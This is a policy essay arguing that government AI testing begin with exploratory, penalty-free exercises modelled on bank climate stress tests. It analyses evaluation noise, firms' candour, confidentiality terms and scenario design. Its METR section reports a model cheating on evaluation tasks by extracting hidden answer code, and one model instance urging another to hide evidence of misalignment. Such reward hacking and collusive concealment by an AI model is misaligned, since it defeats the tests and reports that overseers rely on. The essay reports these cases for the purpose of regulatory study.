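# Exploratory exercises without consequences as a first stage of government AI testing

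## What an exploratory exercise is and why it is proposed for AI

An exploratory exercise is a test that a public supervisor runs to learn about a risk and how well firms can assess it, with no penalty or requirement attached to the result. Bank supervisors have used such exercises most visibly for climate change. They gave banks and insurers a hypothetical course of events, called a scenario, and asked them to work out how it would affect their business. The supervisors said beforehand that the answers would not change how much capital any firm had to hold. Governments that test artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they want to know how large a risk is before anyone can measure it well enough to base a rule on the measurement. The proposal is therefore to begin AI testing with exercises of this kind and leave binding rules for later.

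### How an ordinary stress test works

A stress test is an exercise in which a supervisor sets a severe hypothetical scenario and firms, or the supervisor, estimate the losses it would cause. For a bank, they also estimate how much capital would remain. Capital is the money a bank has from its owners, as opposed to what it owes depositors and lenders, and it absorbs losses first. A capital requirement is the minimum amount of capital a bank must fund itself with. Supervisors express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

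In the 2026 American test, for example, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, tested 32 large banks against a scenario of severe global recession in which unemployment peaks at 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent. The banks supplied financial data, which the Federal Reserve ran through its own models with the scenario. Projected losses over nine quarters came to more than $708 billion, including roughly $200 billion on credit cards. Income over the same period offset part of these losses. The banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, still above the regulatory minimum of 4.5 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026).

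In a normal year, a bank's result has consequences because it helps determine the bank's stress capital buffer, an extra layer of at least 2.5 per cent that grows with the fall in the bank's capital ratio under the scenario. The full requirement is the 4.5 per cent minimum plus this buffer, plus a surcharge for the banks that matter most to the world's financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) gives requirements of 11.6 per cent for Citigroup (4.5 + 3.6 + 3.5), 7.0 per cent for Northern Trust, and 16.0 per cent for DB USA, Deutsche Bank's American holding company, whose buffer accounts for 11.5 of the 16.0. A bank whose capital falls below its full requirement faces automatic limits on payouts to shareholders and on discretionary bonuses, according to Banking Exchange's *Fed to introduce capital restrictions on large banks*.

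This is a binding regime, meaning a set of rules under which a test result, or a failure to test properly, can lead to a legal requirement, restriction or penalty. The link between result and consequence can be looser than in the United States. Under its approach to stress testing from 2025 onwards, the Bank of England compares each bank's lowest capital level in the scenario with a "hurdle rate", the capital it expects the bank to keep throughout, and treats the result as one input among several when it sets capital buffers. As of 2024, no British bank had been required to submit a plan to raise capital because of a stress test since 2016.

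Even in the United States, the link between test results and capital requirements can be suspended. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to keep existing buffers until 2027 because its loss models were out for public comment. RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) quotes its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, as saying that waiting would allow it "to correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile. So a test with about fifteen years of practice behind it ran for a year without changing any bank's capital requirement while the supervisor revised its models. It was still not an exploratory exercise, because the Federal Reserve published each bank's result by name and the old buffers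 stayed in force.

### What makes an exercise exploratory

The tools are mostly the same, but the purpose differs. The Bank of England's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) calls the Bank's climate test a "learning exercise" on the grounds that expertise in modelling climate risk was in its infancy, among supervisors as much as among firms. The Bank had already run exploratory scenarios on a long spell of low interest rates and on a severe shortage of liquidity, the ready money that banks need to meet withdrawals.

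A supervisor who wants to know whether firms can assess a risk has to let them assess it themselves. In the American climate pilot, the participating firms, not the Federal Reserve, produced all the estimates. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks of the euro area, likewise did not change the banks' calculations, according to its *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022). In the ordinary American test, the Federal Reserve's models produce the estimates because the results have consequences.

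The scenarios can also be milder than the word "stress" suggests. The ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, ran an exercise that looked 30 years ahead, whereas an ordinary test covers three to five. Its report, *A first assessment of financial risks stemming from climate change* (2021), warns that none of the scenarios contained a recession, only slower growth. For such reasons, the FSB (Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities) described the early climate exercises as largely exploratory and not comparable to traditional stress tests. *Stress-testing banks for climate change* (Baudino and Svoronos, 2021) notes that some authorities avoid the term "stress test" and speak of "scenario analysis" instead. Participants cannot pass or fail an exercise of this sort, so it is a mistake to read a small projected loss as a pass.

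The main climate exercises were these:

- **France, July 2020 to April 2021:** the ACPR ran a voluntary pilot with nine banking groups and 15 insurance groups.
- **United Kingdom, June 2021 to May 2022:** the Bank of England (2022) put three scenarios to the largest banks and insurers.
- **Euro area, 2022:** the ECB tested 104 banks and asked 41 of them for full loss projections.
- **United States, 2023:** the Federal Reserve ran a pilot with six of the largest banks.

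The Dutch central bank ran a climate stress test in 2018, which Baudino and Svoronos also review. The ACPR (2021) called its later exercise a world first, which is true only if it means the first exercise of that breadth in which the firms did the assessing.

### What "without consequences" can exclude

The phrase "without consequences" covers at least four separate promises: no higher capital requirement, no worse supervisory rating, no publication of results by name, and no enforcement. An authority can make one of these promises without the others, and the four climate exercises differ in which ones they included.

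All four kept the results separate from capital requirements. According to Baudino and Svoronos, the prevailing official view in 2021 was that a requirement would be premature while the exercises were preliminary and the results so uncertain. The ECB, however, ruled out only a *direct* effect on capital that year through Pillar 2 guidance, which is the amount of capital the ECB tells each bank it expects above the binding minimum.

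The Federal Reserve's pilot came much closer to being free of consequences than the ECB's 2022 exercise. The Federal Reserve stated that its pilot had no capital or supervisory implications. The ECB fed its results "from a qualitative point of view" into the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, its regular assessment of each bank. It also sent every participant individual feedback and expected action in response. Because that assessment underlies the ECB's capital decisions for individual banks, a poor result could in principle have affected a bank's capital requirement later, through a supervisor's judgement.

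Publishing results has consequences that the supervisor does not control, because investors and journalists can act on a bad figure whatever the supervisor has promised. The Bank of England expects to publish the results of its capital-setting tests for each bank, but those of exploratory exercises probably only in aggregate. It did publish the list of participants in the climate exercise, which exposed them much less than ranking them by their results would have.

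Enforcement, in the broad sense of making a firm do something, was the loosest of the four. The Bank of England said in its guidance that it would not tie a participant's projected losses directly to required actions, but that the submissions might inform supervisory policy and guide further work between firms and supervisors. Jones (2021) reported for Reuters that there would be no specific follow-up actions in France. On the same occasion, Denis Beau, a deputy governor of the Bank of France, told banks and insurers that they now needed to step up their efforts.

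These promises did not excuse careless work. The Bank of England wanted each return (the figures, documents and answers that a participant submits) to come with board papers, a record of what senior managers had challenged, and a statement of how the firm had satisfied itself that the return was accurate. A supervisor can promise not to act on a large projected loss and still object to a return that nobody checked. The promise also did not bind later exercises. Under the Bank's current approach, any stress test can serve as an input to capital buffers.

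### Government testing of AI in late 2026

Governments test AI through public institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, mostly by agreement with AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes the first "core function" of the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, as developing and conducting evaluations of advanced systems. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or is prevented from doing. The first legal powers now exist alongside these agreements. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself and to fine the companies that provide them.

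The literature on AI testing already includes the comparison with banks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites both a page on bank examination by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, and OpenAI's account of an external evaluation of its model GPT-6 Astra.

The case for an exploratory stage begins with the limits of AI evaluations. *Certified Safe* considers how a government might approve frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, before a developer proceeds, and judges that an effective certification plan is unlikely without significant advances in the breadth and depth of evaluations. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that a legal duty to evaluate models should stay rather abstract for now, since developers have only recently applied these methods to the risks of frontier systems. It adds that elicitation,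 the work of drawing out what a model can do, can significantly raise measured capability. A low score may therefore reflect a weak test, much as a low estimate of climate losses may reflect a crude model. Both works are two years old and cannot establish how good evaluations are today, but a low score will remain ambiguous even as AI models improve.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path from testing to binding rules. Developers share the results of their own safety tests. Independent bodies, including the public institutes, begin to run tests too, with access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Eventually, regulators use this evidence to decide whether a company may release a high-risk model, and they can demand more tests or stronger protections if the evidence falls short.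 An exploratory exercise would come before this last, binding step. Every participating developer would answer the same questions about the same scenario, which separate agreements would not guarantee, and no release would depend on the answers.

The analogy has two weak points. First, a central bank can promise not to use its power to change capital requirements, but an institute without legal powers has no such power, so its promise gives a developer less reason to take part and be candid. Second, although participation in the French pilot was also voluntary, the ACPR supervised the participating banks in the rest of their business, and such an institute has no similar authority over developers.

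The other weak point is speed. The Bank of England published its discussion paper in December 2019 and its results, which described balance sheets from the end of 2020, in May 2022. Figures seventeen months old are still useful for a loan book, which changes slowly, but an AI developer may well have replaced the tested model in that time.

### Developers' models and other firms' exposure

An AI exercise can examine an AI developer's models or how far other firms depend on AI. The two kinds of exercise need different participants and scenarios, and usually different authorities.

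An exercise for an AI developer would examine the model and its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A scenario might suppose that a skilled attacker tries to use the model against a power company. The developer would then submit evaluation results and documents, rather than the effects on a balance sheet that a bank would report. Dangerous capability has no common measure comparable to a bank's losses in dollars. Much of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, which weakens the developer's own motive to find dangerous capabilities.

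The method is much easier to apply to a bank that uses AI to approve loans. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) starts from model risk, the harm that can follow when a firm acts on a model's wrong or misused output, and emphasizes that the firm bears that harm. A supervisor, which already has legal authority over the bank, can set a scenario in which the model errs, ask the bank to estimate its losses and compare them with its capital. This second exercise would still be needed if the developer's results were good, because a model that does well in evaluations can cause large losses if many banks rely on it for the same decision and it errs for all of them at once.

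*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that current stress tests do not assess correlated failures of AI models. It proposes a test that exposes many firms' models to the same extreme signal at once and measures how similar the models are. It also recommends capital surcharges for highly correlated models, though it presents its recommendations as dependent on the assumptions of a theoretical model. An exploratory version would keep the scenario and the similarity measure but leave out the surcharge until supervisors had seen whether firms can supply the data.

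## Deciding whether the exercise should carry consequences

The case for running an exercise first and leaving surcharges, fines or release bans for later rests on four premises:

1. The measurements are too noisy to punish anyone on.
2. Firms answer more candidly when the results cannot hurt them.
3. A rule written too early fixes a poor method in place.
4. What a supervisor learns now makes the later rule better.

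Evidence from AI testing directly supports only the premise about noise. The evidence on candour is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from banking, pollution control and aviation. The premises about early rules and later learning are plausible, but they are largely assumptions.

### Noise in the measurement

A June 2026 post by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how much one scoring choice can affect a result. METR had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need for a task that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing.

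METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. It runs the model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve's two parameters are *h*, the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, and *β*, which sets how steeply that chance falls (METR, 2026). METR chooses the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A two-hour horizon thus describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

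METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows the result under an invented law that bans the release of any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

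| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Invented 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Met |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Broken |

The model and its runs are the same in every row, so whether OpenAI may release it depends only on the scoring rule. Writing METR's standard rule into the law would still leave the result uncertain, because the interval of 5 to 40 hours includes the 24-hour limit. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the limit is well above that. Smaller choices can also matter near the limit. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that different conventions for timing the human experts could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25,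 enough to turn 20 hours into 25.

The standard rule would also give a developer facing a ceiling less reason to train out cheating. It counts a cheating run as a failure, so a model that cheats more can get a shorter horizon. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions influences how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions could push a model above or below the ceiling.

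METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The noise is therefore a good argument against an automatic penalty tied to one number, but a much weaker one against a consequence that rests on expert judgement of several kinds of evidence. The Bank of England uses its ordinary stress tests in roughly this second way.

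### What error rates mean for a penalty

Suppose a test catches 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 per cent of safe ones. A supervisor applies it to 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 7 dangerous models and 27 safe ones, and misses 3 dangerous ones. If each flag brought a fine, 27 of the 34 fines would fall on developers of safe models.

In general, if *s* is the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all models that are dangerous, then

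share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A much better test might catch 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones. If 10 models in 100 are dangerous, it raises 14 flags per 100 models on average, of which nearly a third are wrong, and misses one dangerous model in every 200 tested. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, just 16 per cent of its flags are right. No one knows the true value of *p* for advanced AI models, so even a supervisor who knew both error rates exactly could not say how far to trust a flag.

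Whether to act on a doubtful flag also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a dangerous model alone and *C* the harm from restricting a safe one, and assume that a restriction prevents *H* entirely. Acting on every flag from the poorer test is worthwhile if 7*H* exceeds 27*C*, or if *H* is more than about four times *C*. Delaying a safe product by a month does far less harm than a successful attack on a power grid, so even a poor test could justify a temporary hold, though not a fine that presumes the developer did something wrong.

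A flag can also lead to a second test. If the poorer test is repeated on the 34 flagged models and its errors are independent each time, about 13 flags remain and 38 per cent of them are correct, but the number of dangerous models missed rises from 3 to about 5. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because two tests that share a scoring rule will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Whether firms are more candid when nothing is at stake

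Banks seem to adjust their answers when results matter. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the 2014 and 2016 European Banking Authority tests, in which banks project their own losses under the supervisor's scenarios. They estimated how each bank's projected losses would have changed had it kept its old models. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenarios made the model changes that reduced losses most, so projected losses stayed smooth from one test to the next. Supervisors had scrutinised the projections and compared them with benchmarks (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*).

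Weaker banks also improve their balance sheets shortly before the test. *Gaming the Test?* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) found that the lowest-scoring quarter of banks raised their capital ratios by 2 percentage points beforehand, but found no significant effect for the top quarter.

Niepmann and Stebunovs report that an earlier analysis by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara, whose method they borrowed, found the 2011 and 2014 tests informative and unbiased. None of these studies observed the same banks with nothing at stake, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Consequences can distort answers, but removing them may lead participants to do less work without making them more candid.

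American environmental enforcement offers a closer test. Since 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. A firm avoids the entire punitive part of the fine if it has a systematic audit programme, discloses the violation within 21 days and corrects it within 60. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures of reporting and record-keeping made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations but 17 per cent of the others. In one case, the telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to notify authorities of batteries containing sulphuric acid.

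The comparison somewhat overstates how much the firms held back. The EPA's policy excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm, so a firm had little reason to disclose its worst violations. Still, a supervisor who offers leniency and then counts the disclosures could easily mistake a large number of trivial ones for openness.

The threat of enforcement also seems to encourage disclosure. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) studied the same EPA policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and also if they had recently been subject to enforcement. This suggests that firms disclose more when disclosing is safe but hiding violations is still risky, which fits poorly with the idea that candour comes from removing every threat.

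Aviation comes nearest to combining the two. In August 2001 Denmark made it compulsory to report flight safety incidents, with confidentiality and no punishment for the people who report. It described the system in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. According to *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in reports. But the people who report in Denmark are typically pilots and air traffic controllers, who fear losing a job or a licence. An AI developer may also fear losing customers, investors or a lead over its rivals.

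There is little evidence from AI itself. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by one GPT-5.6 Sol instance to get another to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR had no power to penalise OpenAI. This is one evaluation of one developer, with no comparison case.

A supervisor's promise also doesn't protect a developer in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents. A developer could therefore trust the supervisor completely and still leave its worst findings out of the return.

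### Early rules and later learning

An early rule might have locked in flaws in METR's method. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and in May it added the warning about values above 16 hours. A law that had copied the method in February would have contained a known error within weeks. A capital rule based on the British climate exercise, in which loss estimates varied tenfold, might have made some banks hold more capital because of the model they chose.

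How much this matters depends on who can change the rule. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A regulator that can amend its own technical rules takes less risk by starting early. The Federal Reserve, for example, revised its loss models this year while keeping its tests binding. The premise therefore supports keeping numbers out of statutes at least as much as it supports delaying rules.

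A supervisor will certainly collect information, but that information may not lead to a better rule. Health care gives some reason for doubt. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, which examines proposals to let staff speak to investigators in a protected "safe space", notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that incident reporting improved patient safety.

Developers may also be less candid if the government uses their answers to write later rules. A developer that reveals how easily attackers defeat its safeguards helps the government write a stricter rule for every developer, including itself. The supervisor cannot honestly promise to prevent this, but it can keep a narrower promise not to use a developer's answers to set that developer's own future requirement or as evidence in a penalty case.

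### Objections to leaving consequences out

**Firms may make little effort.** A developer could assign two junior employees, run an old evaluation and report no problems. Requiring board papers and records of internal challenge, as the Bank of England did, makes this harder to hide but not impossible, particularly if the supervisor knows less about the model than the developer does. The better response is to penalise careless submissions, regardless of the model's results. The findings on the EPA's policy suggest that a threat of this kind is useful.

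**Delay does the most damage when harm is already occurring.** A year-long exercise does nothing in the meantime for people whom a model is harming, and the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test attacked outside systems show that some of the dangers are real. One answer is to limit the promise of no consequences to the exercise's results, leaving existing law and emergency powers in force. That works where such powers exist, but a government without them needs an emergency power alongside the exercise, because the exercise alone would leave those people unprotected.

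**Demands for more evidence can postpone rules indefinitely.** Casper and colleagues give examples from tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called the science too uncertain for drastic action on climate. They are partly criticizing *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article in which Bommasani and 16 others argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues warn that such arguments can be used as an excuse for doing nothing.

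Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for instance by banning a use. Process regulation governs how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register a model or document a risk assessment. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to require registration and documentation sooner, because these produce the missing evidence at fairly low cost. The paper lists 15 process measures, including third-party risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

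The two camps disagree less on this than they appear to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats reports of harmful events as a way for regulators to learn, and favours a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. An exploratory exercise is defensible on the same grounds if the government decides before it starts what date or finding will end the exploratory stage.

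In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) objects to a plan for government review of new models because a review without consequences is not oversight. This objection is correct but limited. METR similarly warns readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A government should therefore not present an exploratory exercise as proof that it has AI under control, or let a developer advertise participation as approval.

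### Duties without penalties for results

These objections are strongest against an exercise that imposes no legal duties. A government could still promise not to penalize poor results while legally requiring developers to take part, answer truthfully, and report and repair any serious dangers they find. It could fine developers for refusing to take part, lying, or failing to report a serious danger, but a developer that honestly reported a poor result would only have to make the repairs.

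Requiring developers to take part needs a statute that defines who is covered, lets a named authority demand access to models and documents, and penalises refusal. The United States has no such federal statute. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five major American developers gave the Commerce Department's testing centre early access under voluntary agreements, and that the centre lacked permanent legal standing. An executive order of 2 June set up another voluntary scheme, with access for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

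Bills in Congress would supply the power, and some would go further. The Hawley–Blumenthal proposal would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would fine violators by the day. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. That goes beyond the middle course, because a bad result could stop a release even if the developer had cooperated fully.

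To enforce truthful answers, the authority needs the power to inspect the records behind a developer's return and to penalise statements the developer knew were false or misleading. The law has to distinguish these statements from honest estimates that turn out wrong. Otherwise any poor forecast could be an offence, and developers would again face penalties for their results. Whistleblowers also need protection, because employees may be the only people who know that a company left out its worst evaluation.

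The duty to **report serious dangers** must specify what counts as a serious danger, how soon to report it and to whom. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) sets out. A draft bill by the AI developer Anthropic would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For an exercise, the definition should include dangers that a test reveals before anyone is hurt, because a duty to report only incidents could miss them.

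Repair is the hardest duty to reconcile with a promise of no consequences. The authority needs the power to order a fix by a set date and, if a danger is grave enough, to hold the model back until then. The developer may experience this as a penalty. The order differs from a penalty in its trigger, which should be a specific danger confirmed by further testing, such as a reliable way around a safeguard, and never a score above a threshold. With the poorer of the two invented tests, all 34 flags would lead to more testing, but only confirmed dangers would lead to an order.

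The threshold for holding a model back is a political choice. Anthropic's draft sets it very high. The government would have to ask a federal judge to act, and could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. Anthropic would itself be subject to the law, so its preference for a high threshold is unsurprising. The NSA bill sets a much lower one.

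### Confidentiality terms

Participants will want to know who sees their returns, and the supervisor needs to keep control over its own findings. METR gave up some of that control in its agreement with OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sides understood informally that this review was for trade secrets, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A public authority should let participants check a draft for trade secrets and factual errors within a fixed period, but keep the final decision on publication.

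Participants should get these terms in writing before they submit anything:

- The authority uses returns for the exercise and for drafting general rules, and not as evidence in a penalty case about the result.
- Staff who leak a return commit an offence. Danish aviation law has such a provision, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.
- Published findings leave out names and any detail that would help an attacker.
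- The protection lapses for answers that the participant knew to be false, and for serious dangers that it concealed.

Protection from private lawsuits requires legislation, because a supervisor cannot bind the courts. Several American states have passed laws that keep documents from environmental self-audits out of court. The EPA opposed the broadest of these as "secrecy and amnesty" policies, with some reason, since a company could use such a law to withhold evidence that injured people need. A narrower law could protect the return itself and leave the underlying records open to the courts. But it would leave companies with more reason to avoid recording dangers than a broad law would.

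Removing names may not achieve much either. EU aviation law combines compulsory reports with mandatory removal of identifying details, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI incidents, using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports to hide any single one. Aviation has many pilots and controllers, but an exercise with five AI developers has only five possible sources, so a reader who knows the industry could probably match an anonymous finding to its developer. With so small a group, the authority may have to delay publishing some findings until the developer has repaired the fault or withdrawn the model.

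## Writing the scenario and the instructions

Once a supervisor has decided what it will do with the results, it has to tell participants what to assume, what to calculate and what to send back. The Federal Reserve's 2023 climate pilot is a good model, partly because the Federal Reserve later described in detail how the banks carried out its instructions and where their methods differed.

### What the Federal Reserve asked for

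The six participating banks were Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. The Federal Reserve (2023) released the instructions on 17 January 2023 and said that it would publish no results for individual firms. The banks had until 31 July to reply, according to *Federal Reserve Issues Instructions for its Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2023), a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In the meantime they could ask questions, and the Federal Reserve would share anonymised questions and general answers with all six.

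Each bank worked from the loans it held on 31 December 2022 and assumed that the size and riskiness of its loan book would not change. This assumption, called a static balance sheet, isolates the effect of the scenario on existing loans, but it leaves out anything the bank might do to protect itself, such as lending less in flood zones.

The physical-risk part of the pilot dealt with damage from extreme weather to the homes and commercial buildings that secured the banks' loans. Each bank worked through two disasters. The Federal Reserve specified the first, a severe hurricane in the Northeast, because all six banks had substantial property loans there. Each bank chose the second for itself, picking a hazard and another region that mattered to its own business. Both disasters struck on 1 January 2023 under climate conditions that might prevail in 2050. The banks estimated the effects over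 one year and assumed that the government gave no aid. They did this at three severities:

- **100-year loss:** a loss with a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, under moderate warming and with existing insurance.
- **200-year loss:** a loss with a 0.5 per cent chance, under stronger warming and with existing insurance.
- **200-year loss without insurance:** the same loss with no public or private cover.

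The transition-risk part covered the cost of moving to a low-carbon economy, using two scenarios from the Network of Central Banks and Supervisors for Greening the Financial System. In one, governments keep their current climate policies. In the other, they immediately introduce stringent policies to reach net zero emissions by 2050, and the price of emitting carbon rises. The banks estimated the effects on corporate and commercial property loans for each year from 2023 to 2032.

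For every loan, a bank reported the probability that the borrower would fail to repay and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. It sent these figures in data templates, with supporting documents and answers to questions about how it governed climate risk, how it had produced its estimates, what the results were, and what it had learned and planned to do.

The instructions allowed banks to use models that they had not yet fully validated, meaning independently checked to see whether they work. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) explains that the purpose was to build capacity. The permission did not cover models that a bank also used in its everyday decisions, so banks could not use the pilot as an excuse to leave those unchecked. Most of the banks said they had too little time for a full audit of the exercise.

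### From a hurricane to a default probability

Most banks estimated the damage to each property, subtracted the uninsured part from the property's value, and put the lower value into their existing credit models.

Suppose a house is worth $400,000 and its owner owes $280,000, or 70 per cent of its value. A hurricane does $100,000 of damage. If insurance pays all but $10,000, the house is treated as worth $390,000 and the loan is 72 per cent of its value. Without insurance, the house is treated as worth $300,000 and the loan is 93 per cent of its value. The bank's credit model assigns the second loan a higher default probability because owners with little equity default more often.

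Some of the banks acknowledged that their models assume borrowers will behave as they did in the past. The historical data contain no example of widespread damage that neither insurance nor government aid covered, so no one could have checked the models used for the most severe version against a similar event.

### What the banks found

The banks' estimates are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise of 100 basis points means one extra default for every 100 loans. The table gives the results for the most severe version, a 200-year loss without insurance.

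| | Common hurricane in the Northeast | Hazard chosen by each bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average default probability, commercial property | About 40 basis points | About 260 basis points |
| Rise in average default probability, homes | About 10 basis points | About 110 basis points |
| Commercial property loans with a change above 500 basis points | 1.4% | 9.2% |
| Home loans with a change above 500 basis points | 0.3% | 4.3% |

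For commercial property, the banks expected about 4 more defaults per 1,000 loans after the common hurricane and about 26 more after the disasters they had chosen. Most of the risk was in small areas with badly damaged property, so the averages understate the effect on those places.

The figures are also much less reliable than they look. The Federal Reserve made basic quality checks but did not independently verify the estimates, and it warned that the banks' methods varied too much for easy comparison. The averages cover only five of the six banks because the sixth used an incompatible method. They also weight every loan equally, regardless of size, so they can't be converted into a dollar loss.

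In the transition-risk part, the average default probability for corporate loans was about 30 basis points higher in the net-zero scenario than under current policies, and for commercial property loans it was about 100 basis points higher. Most of the banks regarded both scenarios as orderly and saw little difference between them over ten years. The carbon price rose sharply in the net-zero scenario, but growth and employment stayed healthy, and the banks' credit models respond mainly to such conditions. The Federal Reserve therefore learned little from the exercise about how the banks would fare in an abrupt or disorderly transition.

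It did produce one useful comparison, because some companies had borrowed from more than one of the six banks. For more than 20 per cent of the loans to these companies, the banks' estimates of the transition's effect on the same borrower differed by over 100 basis points. For almost 6 per cent, they differed by over 500. The borrower and the scenario were the same, so the differences must come from the banks' methods, their data or the terms of the loans. A supervisor can create this kind of comparison deliberately by giving every participant a few identical cases.

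### Missing data and outside vendors

The banks often lacked basic facts about the buildings that secured their loans, such as construction materials, number of floors and renovation history, and filled the gaps with national or regional averages supplied by vendors. All six banks had gaps in their insurance data, especially for commercial property. Some had the information but had not recorded it consistently enough to add it up. For the transition, the banks lacked emissions figures for many private companies and estimated them from industry averages or statistical models.

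Most of the banks hired vendors to fill these gaps or to do part of the modelling. For the physical-risk part, several used commercial catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and the damage from each. The vendors kept the workings of their models secret, and there was little historical data to test them against, so the banks could not readily judge how well the models performed. If several banks buy the same vendor's model, their estimates may agree only because they share that model's errors.

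A supervisor learns about these gaps only by asking about them in the instructions. If the Federal Reserve had collected only default probabilities, a figure derived from an actual insurance policy would have looked the same as one derived from a guess.

### Common scenarios and scenarios chosen by firms

A common scenario should make results comparable, but the Federal Reserve left part of its hurricane scenario to the banks. The instructions fixed the region and the severity, and each bank determined the storm's path, wind speed and rainfall. Some banks picked one simulated storm, some averaged several, and others moved the paths of historical storms over areas where they had many loans. The banks also disagreed about how much of the damage came from flooding and how much from wind, and about whether a storm reduces the value of land as well as buildings.

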